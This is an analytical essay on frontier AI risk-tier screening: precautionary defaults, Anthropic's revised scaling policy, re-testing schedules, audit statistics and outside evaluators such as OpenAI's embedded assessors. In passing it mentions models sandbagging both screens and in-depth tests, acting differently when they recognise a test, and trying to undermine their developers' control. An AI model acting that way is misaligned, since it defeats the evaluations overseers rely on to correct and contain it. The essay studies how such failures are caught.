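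Precaution also makes the high tier less informative. In the example, a model in the high tier has a 75% chance of being dangerous when the screen falls short by up to 20 points, but only a 60% chance when the shortfall can reach 40. A government that hears "High" for every new model may stop treating it as a warning. Developers can limit this problem by reporting whether they have confirmed a capability or only failed to rule it out. OpenAI did this for Astra, so outsiders could tell that the 1 September announcement was more serious than the one on 7 August.

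Vague thresholds are harder to deal with. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the company had ruled out a threshold, but the policy didn't specify how confident they had to be. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticized the company for saying that Opus 4 didn't need ASL-4 when it hadn't publicly defined ASL-4. Anthropic had promised in its 2023 policy to do so before it reached ASL-3. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated and pointed to a revision from October 2024.

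The criticism is fair about the safeguards. The 2025 policy did describe the biological capability expected to require ASL-4, which was substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme. But "substantial" leaves much to judgement, and an outsider couldn't easily show that Anthropic had judged wrongly.

### Why Anthropic replaced its fixed tiers

Anthropic changed its approach on 24 February 2026, after finding its preset capability levels far more ambiguous than expected. It gave biology as an example of a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial it supported had also been inconclusive, partly because stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.

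Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act, but its uncertainty weakened its public case. It also thought a single company might be unable to meet the requirements of the higher tiers, citing a report by the research organization RAND which concluded that security against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible. Anthropic argued in the new policy that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

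The new policy has no fixed lists of safeguards for future tiers, which Anthropic had come to see as "overly rigid". It recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that their models won't make catastrophe significantly more likely. Anthropic committed itself to a shorter list of measures, including protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for models that can help novices make chemical or biological weapons. It also promised to publish risk reports every three to six months that cover the evidence about each model's capabilities, the safeguards, the remaining risk, and why it considers that risk justified.

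Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite, gave a more personal account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He credited the old policy with making Anthropic much better at stopping people from bypassing its models' safeguards against weapons-related requests. But he thought it had begun to distort the company's assessments. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the next thresholds, the policy would have required it to pause or slow development, which would have badly hurt the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

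The tier can also affect the testing because evaluators have a reason to interpret even thorough tests generously when a high tier would be extremely burdensome. A risk report reduces that incentive because a developer can admit that a risk is high without automatically having to stop development.

Karnofsky also argued that there might be a long period when Anthropic could not rule out a danger but could not yet convince anyone else that it was real. A pause during that period would probably look like a false alarm, and competitors would carry on. He accepted that people who distrust AI companies have a fair reason to want binding commitments, because flexible policies leave more room for motivated reasoning. But he argued that a commitment made years in advance may turn out to require the wrong thing.

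Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund assessed the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, an AI governance research organization. Their first reaction was rather negative, mainly because they thought dropping the commitment to pause made it more likely that Anthropic would release models with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the policy, and thought it better for Anthropic to admit its constraints than to retain promises it wouldn't fulfil. They also welcomed the reports' coverage of some models used only inside the company. But they pointed out that Anthropic would still largely be judging itself, since the policy requires independent review of the reports only in narrow circumstances. They also worried that other companies would weaken their commitments without becoming more open. Zvi Mowshowitz was more critical in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy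 v3*, describing the change as abandoning many earlier commitments.

A default rule is most useful when evidence is ambiguous, even though ambiguity is also a good reason to distrust precise thresholds. When tests don't clearly show whether a model is dangerous, someone has to decide which mistake to risk, and a developer deciding case by case has a commercial reason to choose the low tier. The pressure Karnofsky describes could also affect a risk report, because a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to find its risk acceptable.

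His strongest objection is to the possible pause of several years at the higher thresholds. It is weaker against the cannot-rule-out rule at ASL-3, where Anthropic says it implemented the safeguards at reasonable cost and has kept them. The Astra case suggests that a default can also work at a higher tier. OpenAI paused some of the work before it had proved that the model was Critical, and released the model less than four weeks later. But the pause was partial, and OpenAI decided for itself when the safeguards were good enough. Protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers could take far longer.

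Anthropic's new policy retains a conditional version of the old default. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. A model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. The commitment lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

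A default is easier to keep when the safeguards are ready before a model needs them. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 3.7, it concluded that the model didn't need ASL-3 but that a later model might soon. It then developed and tested the ASL-3 protections, so they were ready when it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold.

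## How a wrong tier is discovered and corrected

Precaution guards against a wrong tier only if the developer knows it is unsure which tier is right. When a model clearly fails a screening evaluation, the developer has no such doubt and puts it in the low tier. The model stays there until somebody tests it again, sees it do something it supposedly can't do, or checks the developer's work.

### Scheduled re-testing

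A schedule makes a developer look at a model again even when nothing seems wrong. These are the main rules in force in December 2026.

| Rule | What reopens an assessment | Regular interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy of July 2026 | Release of a significantly more capable model, or a finding that an internal model could pose much greater risks (analysis due within 30 days) | A risk report every three to six months |
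| EU code of practice | Reasonable grounds to think that the case for accepting the risk no longer holds | An updated report on the most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions |
| OpenAI's governance framework | The same grounds, for example after further training, a riskier use or a serious incident | A decision every six months on whether the report needs updating |
| Google's framework | A new version whose added capabilities could undermine the case for accepting the risk | Tied to new versions, not to the calendar |

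Each of Anthropic's reports covers every model that was publicly available as of a date no more than 30 days before publication, so an old model is reviewed at least twice a year. The company's own experts draft the assessment, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. But the policy doesn't require new evidence about an old model, so Anthropic could keep to the schedule by reporting last year's low scores again.

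Neither the EU code nor OpenAI's framework requires an update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed. But a model may be in the wrong tier from the start and never change, even as testers learn to get much more out of it. Microsoft's framework addresses this by committing the company to re-evaluate models at least every six months to account for progress in fine-tuning and tools, according to Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored the written commitments of 12 companies, and seven got 10% or less for specifying how often they would test.

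The interval and the quality of the test together determine how long a mistake lasts. If a developer re-tests every I months, and each test has a chance d of exposing a misplaced model, the average wait is

I / d

If a test is run every six months and detects a wrong tier half the time, finding the error takes 12 months on average. Testing every three months would cut the average to six months, as would a six-monthly test that always worked. These figures assume that each round has an independent chance of detecting the error. If the developer repeats a shallow test that fails for the same reason each time, the error could remain undetected indefinitely, so changing the method can matter more than testing more often.

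### Evidence from use and incidents

The developer usually sees this evidence first because it holds the records of how customers use a hosted model. Under OpenAI's framework, the company can learn of a possible safety incident through automated monitoring, reports from employees and users, and notices from regulators or the press. Staff then judge how severe the incident is, contain it, look for the cause, and report it to the authorities if the law requires. OpenAI also writes down in advance the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might fail, so staff know what to watch for. Google, too, uses what it learns from monitoring after release in its assessments.

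How quickly such evidence arrives depends on the type of danger. The victim of a cyberattack may notice it the same day. Somebody who uses a model to grow a pathogen may leave only ordinary-looking laboratory questions in the developer's records. Developers may also monitor low-tier models less, which would make it harder to notice that they had underestimated one.

A clean record is weak evidence that a model's tier is right. If a misplaced model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, it will almost certainly never cause one, and its record will look the same as a harmless model's. Companies have also promised little monitoring of released models for new kinds of risk. Stelling and colleagues scored nine of the 12 company frameworks at 10% or less on this measure.

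### Why ordinary records hide a screen's misses

Verification bias arises when only the cases that a first test flags get a second, more accurate test. Because of this bias, a developer can't learn its screen's sensitivity from the ordinary results of two-stage testing. The developer knows only about the dangerous models that the screen flagged, so the screen appears to have missed none.

The remedy is to audit the screen by testing randomly chosen cleared models in depth. Suppose a screen flags 270 of 1,000 models, and 90 of those prove to be dangerous. The developer then audits 73 of the 730 cleared models and finds one more. Since it audited a tenth of the cleared models, it should estimate that the screen missed about 10. The estimated sensitivity is then

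90 / (90 + 10) = 90%

A developer that simply added the one discovery to the other 90 would calculate a sensitivity of 90/91, or 99%. An estimate based on one discovery is also very rough, and the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 60% to nearly 100%.

Staff would naturally prefer to audit models that look suspicious. This is a good way to find individual mistakes, but it can't show how common they are unless the developer knows each model's chance of being chosen. For example, the developer could audit at random half of the cleared models that scored just below the cut-off and a tenth of the rest, then count each dangerous model from the first group as two and each from the second as ten to estimate the total.

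The periodic deep dives in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework could serve as audits of this kind if OpenAI, or preferably an outsider, chose the models at random.

### How many audits it takes

If a share r of cleared models are dangerous, the chance that n random audits all find nothing is

(1 − r)^n

A developer can say with 95% confidence that the share is below r once this chance falls below 5%. The table gives the number of audits needed, all of them clean, and their total cost at $1 million each.

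| What the developer wants to show | In-depth evaluation | Clean audits needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% of cleared models are dangerous | Perfect | 59 | $59 million |
| Under 1 in 73 (about 1.4%) are dangerous | Perfect | 218 | $218 million |
| Under 1 in 73 are dangerous | Catches 95% of misplaced models | 229 | $229 million |
| Under 1 in 73 are dangerous | Catches 50% of misplaced models | 436 | $436 million |

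The 5% target is less demanding than it sounds, because meeting it would show only that the screen's sensitivity is above about 62%, assuming the base rate and specificity of the earlier worked example. The 1 in 73 figure is the rate in that example for a screen with 90% sensitivity. At that rate, a sample of 218 would contain about three dangerous models, so the screen would almost certainly fail the audit. A screen would need a sensitivity of about 99.3% to have an 80% chance of passing.

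The last row of the table applies if the screen and the in-depth evaluation tend to miss the same models. If a model sandbags successfully on both, no number of audits will expose it.

There are too few leading models for such large samples. Epoch AI counted more than 30 models above the EU's compute threshold by June 2025, released by 12 developers over more than two years. If the whole industry released 15 a year and its screens cleared 73% of them, auditing every cleared model would take about five years to produce 59 audits and about 20 years to produce 218. By then developers would have replaced both the models and the screens. With 300 models a year, 218 audits would take only one year, but developers would still have to audit nearly every cleared model and would lose the savings that justified the screen.

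Developers could enlarge the sample by auditing minor versions and unfinished models from the same training run. But these probably share the same blind spots, so auditing 50 versions of one model may reveal little more than auditing one.

For a single developer, audits are more useful for catching particular mistakes than for measuring the screen's accuracy. Suppose the screen clears seven models in a year, one of them wrongly. Auditing two of the seven at random gives a 29% chance of including that model, while auditing all seven is certain to include it. Random selection also gives staff a reason to do the screening properly, because anyone who accepts a suspiciously low score knows that a thorough test may follow.

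### Who checks the developer's decision

In all of these cases, the developer checks itself. European rules go furthest in requiring outside checks. The EU code requires independent outside evaluators unless a model qualifies as similarly safe to an earlier one, and Charnock and colleagues report that it treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In practice, evaluators have had much less time. Even the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body with its own specialists, was one of the two groups that had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is under a quarter of the time in the code.

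California relies more on penalties. Stelling and colleagues note that a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. If a framework says a company "may" run a test, skipping that test is hard to treat as a violation.

Federal checks in the United States are voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the September 2026 agreement, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Under deadlines the companies set later, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to have an independent board committee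 review its compliance by the same date. However, Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

It is also unclear whether the auditors will examine risk tiers. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the published description of the controls, which covers monitoring models' alignment and preventing them from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. An auditor could confirm that a company has such controls without repeating any biology tests. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review, about once a year, of whether the company followed its main procedures, but explicitly excludes whether it reached the right conclusions.

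### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the access of employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported later that month that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations:

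- Apollo Research will examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI could detect it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed.
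- Transluce, a nonprofit research group, will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's tests capture behaviour such as deception.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor training runs.

Apollo Research had given the main argument for this arrangement in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders traditionally tested the final version of a model shortly before release, so they could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

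The terms give the assessors some independence. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. It will publish which requests for access OpenAI refused and how those refusals affected its conclusions. It will also give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

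The restrictions are substantial too. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and that it can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

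Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of organizations but thought the pilot fell short of Altman's promise. Both judgements seem right. For finding wrong tiers, though, the scope of the assessments matters more than the access. OpenAI's first assessments concern alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. OpenAI has not announced that any of the four organizations will check whether it put a model in the right tier for biology or cybersecurity. Apollo's and Transluce's findings could still help indirectly, for instance by showing that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

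An outside study of Anthropic came closer to testing a capability threshold. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development. NPR reports that it raised concern about how close leading companies are to automating this work, an ability for which Anthropic's policy sets a threshold.

### How much an outside check can show

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside assessments validate claims about safety and protect against blind spots. Finding a blind spot is much easier than validating a safety claim. Even with a day's access, an evaluator can show that a tier is wrong by getting a low-tier model to do something dangerous. If the evaluator finds nothing, how much that supports the tier depends on how much access they had.

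Suppose a cleared model has a 1 in 73 chance of being dangerous. If a brief outside test would expose half of all misplaced models, a clean result lowers the chance from 1.4% to about 0.7%. If a thorough test would expose 95%, a clean result lowers it to about 0.07%. These detection rates are invented, but Charnock and colleagues explain why access should affect them. They distinguish three levels:

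| Access | What evaluators can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send requests and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Results depend heavily on how well they elicit the model's abilities |
| Grey-box | Also fine-tune the model and see some of its internal calculations | More risk of exposing trade secrets |
| White-box | Also examine and alter its internal activity in full | Greatest security risk |

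With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or repeat ones that failed. They are limited to existing tools, which may be the ones that misled the developer.

Charnock and colleagues suggest giving outside evaluators only black-box access to low-risk models. This saves effort, but it means that a developer's low rating leaves evaluators with the least chance of overturning it. Giving them full access to a few randomly chosen low-tier models would avoid this problem without making full access routine.

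Evaluators also need to be free to publish what they find. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, and all 12 scored 0% for committing not to interfere with outside findings. None scored above 25% for letting outsiders vet or contribute to the design of its capability tests. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%. A company that adopted the best practice among the 12 on every criterion would score only 54%.

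These scores measure written promises rather than conduct, and they are partly out of date because they cover an earlier version of Anthropic's policy. The current version lets outside reviewers of a risk report publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic, as long as they protect confidential information. It also bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company. Anthropic must commission such a review under only two conditions. The first is that a report covers a model that crosses the company's threshold for automated research and also omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The second is that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, asks for a review. A report on a model wrongly placed in a low tier would meet neither part of the first condition if its public version was complete.

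Developers have several reasons for limiting access. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator could leak trade secrets, or work out a model's size and design from the probabilities it assigns to words. An evaluator who works for several companies may accidentally carry knowledge from one to another. A version without refusals would be useful to a criminal who got hold of it. Supervising outsiders takes staff time, and a long evaluation can delay a release. The model may also change so much during 20 business days that the results no longer apply to the version customers get.

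Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage most of these problems with practices from other industries, such as temporary accounts, records of who opened which file, secure rooms and non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI's pilot uses some of these practices, since Transluce's staff will work on site with OpenAI's equipment. These measures protect secrets more than they reduce delay. A company about to release a model will still lose sales during a four-week evaluation, which may be why evaluators so often get only a week.

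### Correcting the tier after release

A developer that discovers its model belongs in a higher tier has the most options if the model runs on the developer's own computers. It can add classifiers, restrict some subjects to vetted customers, or withdraw the model. Adding safeguards may take only days if they already exist for another model. The developer can't take back answers customers have already received. It also has to consider whether anyone stole the weights while the model had only low-tier security.

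Early discovery can change whether screening was worthwhile. Suppose a miss would cause an average loss of $200 million, spread evenly over two years. If the developer finds the mistake after six months and the new safeguards then work fully, the loss falls to $50 million. The correction therefore brings the loss from well above to below the $75 million at which the 90% screen in the earlier example stops being worth using.

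The developer should also look for other models affected by the same mistake. The developer may have cleared later versions because they resembled the model in the wrong tier, and another company may have used that model as a safe reference for its own. Correcting one model's tier can mean re-testing a whole series. If the screen was at fault, every model it recently cleared is in doubt, especially those that scored closest to the cut-off.

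None of the direct remedies works once anyone can download a model's weights. OpenAI acknowledges that after it releases such a model, attackers could fine-tune it to remove refusals or to cause harm, and the company could not add safeguards or revoke access. It could take down the official download and warn governments and the makers of vulnerable software, but existing copies would still work. In the example, the expected loss would stay close to $200 million no matter how soon the developer found its mistake. A developer that plans to publish weights therefore has good reason to skip the screen and test the model in depth before release, including by fine-tuning it on dangerous tasks as an attacker would.
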